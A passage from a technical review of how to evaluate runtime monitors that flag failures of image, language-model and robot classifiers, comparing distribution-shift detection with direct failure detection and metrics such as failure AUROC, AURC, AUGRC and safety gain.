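With ImageNet as the known data, corrupting the images lowered the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.87 to 0.73. A relative version of the Mahalanobis score, the best existing method on clean images at 0.91, fell to 0.51. ViM fell from 0.88 to 0.30, so it usually rated corrupted novel objects as more familiar than corrupted known ones. The Mahalanobis score and ViM both compare an input with stored statistics of clean training features, which no longer describe known objects once corruption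 shifts their features. The size of the effect depends on the data and the network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, ViM fell only from 0.76 to 0.63, about as much as the softmax score.

Lee and colleagues recovered much of the loss on ImageNet, reaching an AUROC of 0.89, with a method that updates itself as batches of test images arrive. It keeps one running average of the features of apparently known images and another for apparently novel ones, then scores each image by its distance to the two averages. In the main tests, half of every batch was novel, far more than most deployed systems would receive. The method still worked with far fewer novel images if it started from a good initial estimate. Its AUROC fell to 0.68, however, when the novel images came from five different sets at once.

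### Li and colleagues' objection

Li, Lu and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of test set. The goal in a separation test is to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution. But feature-based scores measure whether the model's internal representation is atypical, and logit-based scores measure whether its output is unconfident. A classifier that has learned only to tell its own classes apart may lack the information needed to detect inputs from a different distribution. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs needs only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares some of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a dog.

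A network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes. When it was shown dogs, its features for them almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

Li, Lu and colleagues then estimated how well any feature-based score could do by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel images, though a real monitor would not have the novel ones. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of novel classes. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better on the same features.

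Logits have a different weakness, because the model's confidence can be low for reasons unrelated to shift. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label could be right. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Confidence can also be high on unfamiliar inputs, and the same scores were near chance on pictures of striped textures.

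One of their language examples is less convincing. They tested a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of those pairs correctly, in which case flagging them would not have helped the operator.

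Li, Lu and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the extra training examples resembled the novel inputs that appeared later. Training the model to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers improved detection of most novel classes, but cut accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.

Modelling the density of clean data doesn't solve the problem either, as their one-dimensional example shows. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, shifted inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A monitor that uses the exact clean density rates values as more suspicious the further they are from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A monitor that uses a badly wrong density, centred far below 0, rates larger values as more suspicious, and its AUROC is 0.92. The second monitor performs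 better despite its less accurate density because the best score depends on where the shifted inputs lie.

Balachandran calls this critique complementary to the memo finding, because a mislabelled class is a flaw that an evaluator can remove. The corrected tests mostly support Li, Lu and colleagues. In 19 settings without the flaw, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both clean and shifted data reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and scores fitted only to clean data did not match it. Lee and colleagues' method partly avoids the critique because it learns about the novel inputs from the test stream.

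The objection is also about detecting shift, whereas a failure monitor is meant to detect failures. A low-confidence output can be a useful warning even on an ordinary photograph of two objects.

### What a high shift AUROC establishes

A high shift AUROC shows that the score responds to the tested shift at the tested severity, but the result may not hold for other shifts. Gabetni and colleagues trained a detector on clean images and an unlabelled mixture of clean and shifted ones. It averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on the kind of shift it was trained on. When the shifted training images came from ImageNet-C, it averaged 0.64 on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and AI-generated images. Training on AI-generated images transferred better, averaging 0.81 on the other three sets.

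Evaluators should report results for each corruption type and severity separately, since an average over 15 corruptions can hide one that the monitor misses completely. A good result on simulated fog at severity 5 applies only to that condition, so light fog needs a separate test. Measuring how often the model fails in either condition requires labels.

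## Why good separation need not mean good failure detection

For a monitor that responds only to shift, a simple formula links the shift AUROC to the failure AUROC.

### From shift AUROC to failure AUROC

Suppose a monitor's score depends only on whether the input is shifted. Shifted inputs tend to score higher than clean ones, but within each group failures score no higher than correct outputs. Let A be the shift AUROC, w the fraction of failures that occur on shifted inputs, and v the fraction of correct outputs that occur on shifted inputs.

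The failure AUROC compares a random failure with a random correct output. There are four kinds of pair:

| Failure | Correct output | Share of pairs | Chance that the failure scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| shifted | shifted | wv | 1/2 |
| clean | clean | (1 − w)(1 − v) | 1/2 |
| shifted | clean | w(1 − v) | A |
| clean | shifted | (1 − w)v | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

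failure AUROC = 1/2 + (w − v)(A − 1/2)

If a model fails on 5% of 5,000 clean images and 40% of 5,000 shifted images, the clean set contains 250 failures and 4,750 correct outputs, and the shifted set contains 2,000 failures and 3,000 correct outputs. The shifted set therefore contains a fraction w = 2,000/2,250 = 0.889 of all failures and v = 3,000/7,750 = 0.387 of all correct outputs. A shift detector that separates shifted from clean images with an AUROC of A = 0.99 has a failure AUROC of 1/2 + 0.502 × 0.49, or about 0.746. Within the shifted set its failure AUROC is 0.5, so it ranks the 2,000 failures there no better than chance.

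Compare an ideal failure detector, which gives every failure a score of 1 and every correct output a score of 0. The same argument with the roles of shift and failure swapped gives its shift AUROC:

shift AUROC = 1/2 + (f_s − f_c)(F − 1/2)

Here F is its failure AUROC, which is 1, and f_s and f_c are the model's failure rates on shifted and clean data. The result is 1/2 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.675. The two tests therefore rank the monitors in opposite orders:

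| | Shift AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Shift detector | 0.99 | 0.746 |
| Ideal failure detector | 0.675 | 1 |

If the model failed equally often on clean and shifted images, w would equal v and the shift detector's failure AUROC would drop to 0.5, while its shift AUROC would stay at 0.99. If the model failed less often on shifted images, the failure AUROC would be below 0.5.

The result also depends on how much of the test data is shifted. If s is that share and f is the overall failure rate, then

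w − v = s(1 − s)(f_s − f_c) / [f(1 − f)]

With the failure rates from the example, the shift detector's failure AUROC is 0.746 when 50% of inputs are shifted, 0.698 when 10% are, and 0.534 when 1% are, while its shift AUROC stays at 0.99. A benchmark with 50% shifted data can therefore make a shift detector look far more useful than it would be in a system that rarely receives such data.

Most real scores also respond to how hard an input is for the model, so they don't fit the assumption exactly. For these scores, A alone doesn't determine the failure AUROC, so evaluators have to measure all four probabilities in the last column of the first table. A control that tests only corrupted inputs isolates the shifted–shifted row.

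### A perfect shift detector that misses failures

Guérin and colleagues were among the first to test systematically whether measuring separation can replace measuring failure detection. They took three collections of small images as clean data and paired each with nine shifted sets: three with novel classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to make the model fail. They tested two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios.

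Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect shift detector by using the known labels to flag every shifted image and no clean one. This detector catches exactly the failures that come from shifted images, so its detection rate is w. Its alarm precision is f_s, the model's failure rate on shifted images. Even with novel classes, where every shifted image is a failure, the median detection rate was below 93%. It was lower under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where the detector also flagged many correct outputs.

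The 7% figure depends on the mix of images and would often be much worse in use. One of their classifiers was wrong on 6.3% of clean images. If half of all images are novel, about 94% of its errors are on novel images. If only one image in a hundred is novel, that share falls to 14%, and a perfect shift detector would miss the other 86% of errors.

They then compared six real monitors: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, versions of both that clip unusually large internal values (ReAct), the Mahalanobis score and box abstraction. They tested each pair statistically across the 54 scenarios to see whether one monitor was reliably better. The results for detecting shift differed from those for detecting failure. Box abstraction clearly had the highest detection rate for failures but not for shifted images, and the benefit of clipping was clearer for failures.

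This part of the evidence is weaker than the simulation. Each monitor used the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines detection rate and alarm precision, except for box abstraction, which needs no threshold. The best F1 threshold changes with the number of positives, so some of the differences may come from the thresholds rather than the monitors' scores.

Guérin and colleagues also tried building the boxes only from correctly classified training images. This raised the average detection rate of box abstraction from 75% to 77%, while alarm precision stayed at 68%.

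The separation test is best suited to novel classes, because the model cannot be right on them. But covariate shift also causes failures, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that it is unrealistic for most applications to assume that all failures come from novel classes.

### Real scores that separate well but miss errors

Some widely used scores come close to the pure shift detector in the derivation. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores on 56 networks with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet in different ways. They used eight sets of novel images as the shifted data and compared three scores in detail: GRAM, which uses statistics of the network's internal values from many layers; the distance to the nearest training images in feature space; and the maximum softmax probability.

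| AUROC | GRAM | Nearest neighbours | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified against correct clean images | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.848 |
| Novel against correct clean images | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| Novel against misclassified clean images | 0.897 | 0.840 | 0.677 |

GRAM separates novel images from clean ones equally well whether or not the model classified the clean ones correctly, but it detects the model's errors no better than chance. The softmax score is good at detecting those errors, but this lowers its result in the separation test, because misclassified clean images get suspicious scores and are hard to tell from novel ones. For a network with 76% accuracy, the ordinary shift AUROC of the softmax score works out to about 0.85, compared with 0.90 for GRAM.

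Krumpl and colleagues want a shift detector to be unaffected by whether the model was right, so by their standard GRAM is the better score. For a failure monitor the order reverses. If novel images count as failures, every correct output is a clean image, and

failure AUROC = w × (second row) + (1 − w) × (first row)

The softmax score has the highest value in both rows, so it has the highest failure AUROC whatever the share of novel images. When half of all failures are novel images, the formula gives 0.88 for softmax, 0.76 for nearest neighbours and 0.70 for GRAM.

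These figures summarize many networks and test sets, so the order could differ for a particular network or test set. In the study's analysis of shift AUROCs, the pairing of score and network accounted for 21% of the variation, more than either did alone.

Changing the model can produce the same conflict. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix slightly improved accuracy and better separated ordinary photographs from handwritten digits, but it made the network's confidence worse at ranking errors below correct predictions on the photographs.

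They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, and accepting an output only if it passes both. One score is meant to detect novel inputs and the other likely errors. Adding a shift score to softmax confidence helped considerably when the novel images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Even the larger gain may be smaller in practice. Their main measure uses the best pair of thresholds on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse, whereas an operator has to fix both thresholds beforehand.

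### When separation is a fair proxy

The failure AUROC approaches the shift AUROC when w is close to 1 and v is close to 0. This requires the shift to cause most of the failures and most shifted inputs to fail. If a model fails on 0.5% of clean inputs and 90% of shifted ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each, then w is 0.994 and v is 0.091. A shift detector with an AUROC of 0.99 then has a failure AUROC of 0.94.

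The runway experiment shows how the proxy improves as a shift becomes more harmful. On ordinary images, the monitor that checks brightness and other image properties was close to useless: it flagged 20% of the detector's failures and 19% of its correct outputs. On corrupted images it often flagged nearly everything. It gives only an alarm or no alarm, so each AUROC is 1/2 plus half the difference between the shares of positives and negatives that it flags. The rates that Dario and colleagues published give the following AUROCs for equal numbers of ordinary and corrupted images:

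| Corruption and strength | Failure rate on corrupted images | Corrupted images flagged | Shift AUROC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Fog, large | 29% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 32% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 82% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The shift AUROC is the same for all three strengths of noise, because the monitor already flags nearly every image at the lowest strength. The failure AUROC rises from 0.57 to 0.75 only because the runway detector fails more often. Heavy fog raises the detector's failure rate from 20% to 29%, but the monitor flags almost every foggy image, so about 70% of its alarms in fog are false. Frosted blur is more dangerous, because it nearly doubles the failure rate without making the monitor flag more images.

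Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice. That is reasonable if the fallback causes little disruption and the aircraft seldom meets fog. It doesn't help with frosted blur, and most failures on ordinary images would still go undetected.

Reading the network's internal values does not necessarily make a monitor better under shift. The team's box-abstraction monitor flagged 20% of failures and 8% of correct outputs on ordinary images, but 6% of failures and 46% of correct outputs under the heaviest noise. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway completely.

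In other fields, shifts often do no harm. *MOOD* (2026) tests shift detection for networks that predict the properties of materials. The average prediction error was higher on the shifted materials in only 153 of 264 settings. In the other 111, even a perfect shift detector would have given no useful warning of larger errors. Monitors that watch a whole data stream have a similar problem, because detecting a shift is only weakly linked to a loss of coverage (the share of true values that fall within the model's stated ranges).

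Robots fail much more often under some shifts than others. *VLA-Scope* (2026) monitors robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its shift detector, trained on examples of the shifts, had an AUROC of 0.945. The robot failed in 77.5% of episodes with a changed camera but only 27.5% with a changed layout, and every type of shift included both successes and failures. The failure rate over all 1,400 shifted episodes was 46%, so whether the robot will fail remains highly uncertain even when an episode is known to be shifted.

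*VLA-Scope* therefore adds a second component that predicts failure from what the robot has done so far. On the shifted episodes, this component's AUROC for predicting failure was 0.685 after 10 steps and 0.850 after 60. However, it receives only the episodes that the shift detector passes on, which were 1,184 of the 1,400. The other 216 would have had no failure prediction.

Separation tests also do not measure how often a score raises alarms on shifted inputs that the model handles well. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the set of novel classes of that name, tested seven scores with the threshold set to reject 75% of the novel images. All seven rejected correctly classified images considerably more often when those images were corrupted or artistic renditions than when they were ordinary photographs. The scores of correctly classified corrupted images tended to resemble those of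 novel objects, so no threshold could reject most of the novel objects and still accept most of these images.

An engineer can check whether separation is a fair proxy for failure detection only by measuring the model's failure rates on clean and shifted data, which requires labels. *MOOD* notes the same limit in its own comparison of errors, which can explain a result afterwards but cannot predict whether shift detection will work. A rough estimate from a small labelled sample may still be enough to rule the proxy out. If the model gets most of the shifted inputs in that sample right, a high shift AUROC is poor evidence of failure detection.

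### When the data mix changes the winner

Even when we measure failure detection directly, the result still depends on the mix of groups in the data. One score can have a higher AUROC than another in every group and a lower one when the groups are pooled, because pooled AUROC also compares failures in one group with correct outputs in another. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) examined this possibility in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*.

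One of their constructions works as follows, with sun, fog and night standing in for its three groups. Half the outputs in each group are failures. Monitor P gives correct outputs and failures these scores:

| | Correct output | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4 | 5 |
| Fog | 8 | 9 |
| Night | 12 | 13 |

Monitor P separates failures from correct outputs perfectly within each condition, but it scores a correct output in fog above a failure in sun. Monitor Q's scores do not depend on the condition. It scores every correct output 0, and scores each failure 1 with probability 17/24 and −1 otherwise. Its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.708, on any mix of conditions.

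If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of the three conditions, two random cases come from the same condition with probability q₁² + q₂² + q₃². P always ranks such a pair correctly. It ranks pairs from different conditions correctly half the time, so its AUROC is 1/2 + (q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)/2.

| Mix | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| One condition only | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| Two conditions equally | 0.750 | 0.708 |
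| Three conditions equally | 0.667 | 0.708 |

P wins in each condition and on every mix of two, but loses when all three are equally common. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups K, one score can win on every mix of fewer than K groups and still lose on a mix of K. They therefore built an audit that searches all possible mixes. It either certifies that the winner stays ahead, finds a mix that reverses the order, or leaves the comparison unresolved.

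Their main study applied the audit to a language model, and an extension applied it to an image classifier. The image study used ImageNet-C, with 1,000 photographs, 15 types of corruption and three severities. The classifier's error rate ranged from 25% under mild brightening to 93% under severe impulse noise, so the mix could have mattered a great deal. They compared four confidence scores in pairs at each severity, for 18 comparisons in total. They identified the winners on one set of photographs and tested them on a separate set.

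When the corruptions were grouped into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital), the same score won in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons. All 15 winners stayed ahead on every mix of families. When each of the 15 corruption types was its own group, the same score won on every type in 14 comparisons. The audit certified 10 of these, left three unresolved and found one reversal of at least 0.05 AUROC. The reversal occurred at the highest severity, in the comparison of the energy score with the gap between the two largest logits.

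These four scores all come from the same logits, which may be why they mostly kept their order. The language-model results were much less stable. The audit compared 35 uncertainty scores, or 595 pairs, on 11,019 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B, an openly released model, covering multiple-choice exams, questions about a story, school mathematics and trivia. On the half of the data held out for confirmation, one score beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs, but in 66 of those pairs some mix of the tasks reversed the order.

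One such pair consisted of the model's probability for its whole answer and a score based on whether several sampled answers contradict one another. The probability score did better on each of the four tasks, and by 0.080 on an equal mix of them. On a mix of half mathematics and half trivia, it did worse by 0.079. Moving only about 13% of the cases between tasks in one half of the data, or about 17% in the other, was enough to produce a reversal of 0.01.

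Many of the reversals also depend on the failure criterion. For the story questions, the main criterion required an answer to match the stored one exactly, including capitals and punctuation. A more lenient rule changed the label of 676 of the 2,000 answers. Of the 62 reversals of this kind in the first half of the data, only 13 held up at the same mix in the other half under all three criteria the study tried.

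Most of the problem comes from scores that run higher in some tasks than in others. Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its approximate rank within its task, setting the conversion on half of the data and testing it on the other half. This kept the order within each task and removed all 66 reversals. In a smaller test with another language model, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the four scores that had won in every task lost by 0.037 on one mix of tasks. Ranking reduced the loss to 0.026, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

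Ranking within groups discards the information that one group is riskier than another. In the example of clean and shifted images, it would reduce the shift detector's failure AUROC from 0.746 to 0.5. The right comparison therefore depends on how the operator will set the threshold. If each task or condition has its own threshold, only the AUROCs within groups matter, and an evaluator can average them. If all groups share one threshold, score differences between groups also affect which inputs trigger alarms. The evaluator should then pool the groups in the proportions expected in use and check whether plausible changes to those proportions change which monitor performs best.

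## Measuring failure detection directly

Once every test output is labeled correct or failed, an evaluator can check whether the monitor's score distinguishes failures from correct outputs. Several measures do this from the same scores and labels, but they can rank monitors differently because each assesses a different aspect of failure detection.

### Ranking failures above correct outputs

Failure AUROC is the probability that a random failure scores above a random correct output. It doesn't depend on the failure rate, as long as the score distributions for failures and for correct outputs stay the same. An evaluator can therefore add failures to a test set without biasing the result, provided they resemble the failures expected in use.

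Rounding can lower failure AUROC by creating ties between scores. When a classifier is very confident, the computer may round its softmax probability to exactly 1, and the monitor can't rank outputs that share this score. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* measured the effect on a large image network tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding affected 82% of the outputs, and the softmax score had a failure AUROC of 0.859. With the same network and score, the AUROC was 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic.

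A more basic limitation is that failure AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including many that no operator would accept. Suppose the scores of correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One monitor's failures have mean 1.81 and standard deviation 1, and another's have mean 2.87 and standard deviation 2. Both monitors have a failure AUROC of 0.90, but they detect very different shares of failures:

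| False-alarm rate | Detection rate, narrow spread | Detection rate, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 61% |
| 5% | 57% | 73% |
| 50% | 97% | 92% |

The second monitor gives some failures extreme scores and others ordinary ones, so it is much better when an operator can tolerate only a few false alarms, but slightly worse when the operator can tolerate many.

An evaluator who knows what false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate should therefore report the detection rate at that false-alarm rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the chosen share of correct outputs scores above it, then measures the share of failures that also score above it. If the safety requirement fixes the detection rate instead, the evaluator reports the false-alarm rate needed to reach it. Either figure depends on a small part of the data. With 1,000 correct outputs, the ten most suspicious ones determine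 the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and the detection rate may be based on even fewer failures.

### Precision, recall and the failure rate

Operators also want to know how many alarms will be wasted. If f is the failure rate, D the detection rate and A the false-alarm rate, then

alarm precision = fD / [fD + (1 − f)A]

The precision–recall curve plots alarm precision against the detection rate (recall) as the threshold falls. Average precision is a common estimate of the area under this curve. To calculate it, the evaluator computes the alarm precision at the threshold just low enough to flag each failure, then averages these values over all failures.

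Unlike failure AUROC, this area changes with the failure rate. Suppose a monitor ranks six outputs from most to least suspicious as correct, failure, failure, correct, correct, correct. Now replace each correct output with ten copies that have the same score:

| | 2 failures in 6 outputs | 2 failures in 42 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Precision when flagging the first failure | 1/2 | 1/11 |
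| Precision when flagging the second failure | 2/3 | 2/12 |
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Expected precision of random alarms | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The monitor separates failures from correct outputs equally well in both columns, but correct outputs are more common in the second, so more of them score above the failures. An average precision of 0.13 would be very poor in the first column but is respectable in the second, so the figure means little without the failure rate.

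If evaluators add failures to a test set, the failure AUROC may carry over to normal use, but the average precision will be too high. They can correct it by measuring D and A at each threshold and putting the failure rate expected in use into the formula. Readers should also check which outputs count as positives. Some papers use the correct ones, and then even random scores get an average precision of about 0.95 if the model is right 95% of the time.

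### Selective prediction

Selective prediction describes the same system in terms of the outputs it accepts. The system accepts an output when the monitor raises no alarm and rejects it otherwise, perhaps passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is informative, selective risk as well. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. At full coverage, selective risk is the model's failure rate.

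A point on this curve shows, for example, how often a doctor will receive a wrong diagnosis if the system handles 70% of patients. An evaluator can also fix the risk and report the coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for a system that identifies molecules from their mass spectra. It sets a target risk, chooses a threshold meant to meet it, then measures coverage and checks the actual risk on separate data.

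An evaluation also needs a rule for scoring rejected cases. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigns them to a radiologist and does not count them as correctly classified. Counting them as correct would assume that the radiologist never makes a mistake.

Some targets are out of reach for any monitor. If the model is right on a share p of all cases and the system accepts a share c, the accepted cases cannot include more correct outputs than exist. Their accuracy is therefore at most

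min(1, p/c)

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use this ceiling as a check to run before comparing any confidence scores. They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients from their symptoms. On ultra-rare diseases, no model ranked the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. Even a perfect monitor that accepted only a tenth of those cases could not raise accuracy on the accepted cases above 46%, because the models gave too few correct answers to select. Yet one model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so a high failure AUROC does not guarantee a usable system.

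Passing the check doesn't guarantee success either. Exomiser, a tool that ranks genes by how well they match a patient's symptoms, was right in 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases, so the highest possible accuracy at 10% coverage is 100%. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between Exomiser's two highest scores and reached 29.0%.

### From the risk–coverage area to AUGRC

Researchers often summarize the risk–coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident failures.

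Selective risk is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of accepted outputs. A single failure makes it 10% when the system accepts only its ten most confident outputs, but adds only 0.1 percentage points when the system accepts a thousand. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all coverage levels, so it gives more weight to failures with higher confidence. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the exact weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. A failure's weight is −ln(1 − u), where u is the share of all outputs with lower confidence than that failure. The weight is 0.7 at median confidence, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 6.9 at the 99.9th, and it has no upper limit.

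Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong. Its denominator is the same at every coverage level. The area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) weights each failure by u, its confidence percentile written as a fraction, so moving a failure from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile raises its weight by only 11%.

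The two areas can disagree about which score is better. Suppose a model gets three of ten predictions wrong. When the predictions are sorted from most to least confident, the failures are in positions 1, 9 and 10 under score A, and in positions 5, 6 and 7 under score B.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure AUROC | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.197 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.135 |
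| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 14% | 43% |

Score A ranks the failures better overall, but its AURC is much worse because its most confident output is wrong. Traub and colleagues say this violates monotonicity, the requirement that a better ranking with the same accuracy should never get a worse result.

The same problem appeared in real data, in a comparison of two ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-10. One had the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, but its AURC was worse. Four of its 446 errors, all among the most confident 27% of its predictions, caused the first peaks in its risk curve. The images behind these four errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can also magnify labelling mistakes. In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

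The last two rows of the table show that an operator who accepts only the most confident 40% of outputs should choose score B, despite its worse AUGRC. Any average over coverage can hide such a reversal. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a case in which one policy is better at coverages of 50% to 70% and worse at 80%, but still has the better area. Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the area when some coverages are irrelevant, and they recommend selective risk for evaluating a system at a known threshold.

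### What AUGRC adds to failure AUROC

When each output is either right or wrong, AUGRC depends only on the model's accuracy, acc, and the failure AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

This is because AUGRC is the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, the first is a failure and the second has lower confidence. The first is a failure and the second is correct with probability acc · (1 − acc), and the failure then has the higher confidence with probability 1 − failure AUROC. Both are failures with probability (1 − acc)², and the first then has the higher confidence half the time.

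For an accuracy of 0.9 and a failure AUROC of 0.8,

AUGRC = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1²/2 = 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023

Random scores would give 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.05, and a perfect ranking would give 0.005. An AUGRC of 0.023 means that 2.3% of all outputs are undetected failures, averaged over all levels of coverage.

For a fixed model, accuracy is constant, so AUGRC falls linearly as failure AUROC rises. The two measures therefore rank scores in the same order, and their agreement is not extra evidence.

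AUGRC is useful when the monitor changes the model. Some methods need a different training procedure or average several runs of the network, and this changes which outputs are wrong. A method could even raise its failure AUROC by making the model fail on additional cases that are easy to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* gives an example. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate confidence, had a higher failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 than a softmax score averaged over runs with random parts of the network switched off, but the averaging method had a more accurate classifier. Traub and colleagues found that the averaging method had a lower AUGRC than ConfidNet on both sets, at 0.0046 against 0.0047 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 against 0.058 on CIFAR-100.

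The formula also fixes the relative weight of accuracy and failure detection. When failures are rare, AUGRC is roughly the failure rate times (1 − failure AUROC), so halving the failure rate lowers AUGRC about as much as raising failure AUROC from 0.8 to 0.9. This weighting seems a reasonable default, but it doesn't reflect how serious a false alarm is.

### How many labels a comparison needs

All these measures need labels, and comparing confidence scores can require more labels than comparing accuracies. When two classifiers give the same answer on an image, its label doesn't affect which one is more accurate, but it can affect which has the lower AUGRC, because a shared error adds more to the AUGRC of the classifier that gave it higher confidence.

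Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, calculated how many labels must be known before the remaining ones can no longer change the winner of a comparison. Across 108 comparisons on nine datasets, this took 56–57% of the labels on average, even with the most useful labels chosen in hindsight. In tests with pretrained image classifiers, a procedure without hindsight needed 68–91% of 10,000 labels to find the score with the lowest AUGRC. Accepting any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the lowest reduced this to 50–67%.

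These counts are the number of labels needed to be certain about one particular set of images, whatever the unread labels are. A random sample can give a good estimate with far fewer labels. Still, the result means that an evaluator cannot save work by labelling only the images on which the models disagree.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The detection rate is a share of failures and the false-alarm rate is a share of non-failures, so they don't directly measure how much a monitor changes the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work that the system loses because of the monitor.

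In the simplest version, every failure is equally dangerous and every false alarm equally costly. The three measures are then shares of all cases:

- Safety gain = fD, the share that are failures with an alarm
- Residual hazard = f(1 − D), the share that are failures without an alarm
- Availability cost = (1 − f)A, the share that are correct outputs with an alarm

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the failure rate. Residual hazard is the generalized risk at the chosen threshold, so AUGRC is residual hazard averaged over coverage. Selective risk is residual hazard divided by the share of cases without an alarm.

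Dario and colleagues used this version for the three monitors around their runway detector. The table gives their results on ordinary images. Its last two columns are calculated from the three published measures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarm precision | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
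| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Box abstraction | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Approach cone and box abstraction | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch 48% of the failures and cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but they reject 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting 41% of images at random would catch 41% of the failures. The detector still fails on 17.7% of the images the monitors accept.

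Monitors that rarely flag the same failures are not necessarily useful, since random alarms also overlap little. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain, 0.097, nearly matches the sum of their separate gains, 0.127. If the monitors raised alarms on failures independently of one another, the combined gain would be about 0.102. Adding the image-property check to the other two monitors raises the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108. About 18% of the extra rejected images are failures, the same share as among all the images that the other two monitors accept, so on ordinary images the check adds no more than random rejection would.

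The result is more extreme under mild Gaussian noise, which makes the image-property monitor reject practically every image. The safety gain is 0.319, the residual hazard is 0.000 and the availability cost is 0.679. Turning the detector off would do as well. Under medium and heavy noise, the availability cost falls to 0.400 and 0.184, but only because the detector produces fewer correct outputs for the monitor to reject. Alarm precision rises from 32% to 60% and 82% for the same reason, matching the failure rate at each noise level.

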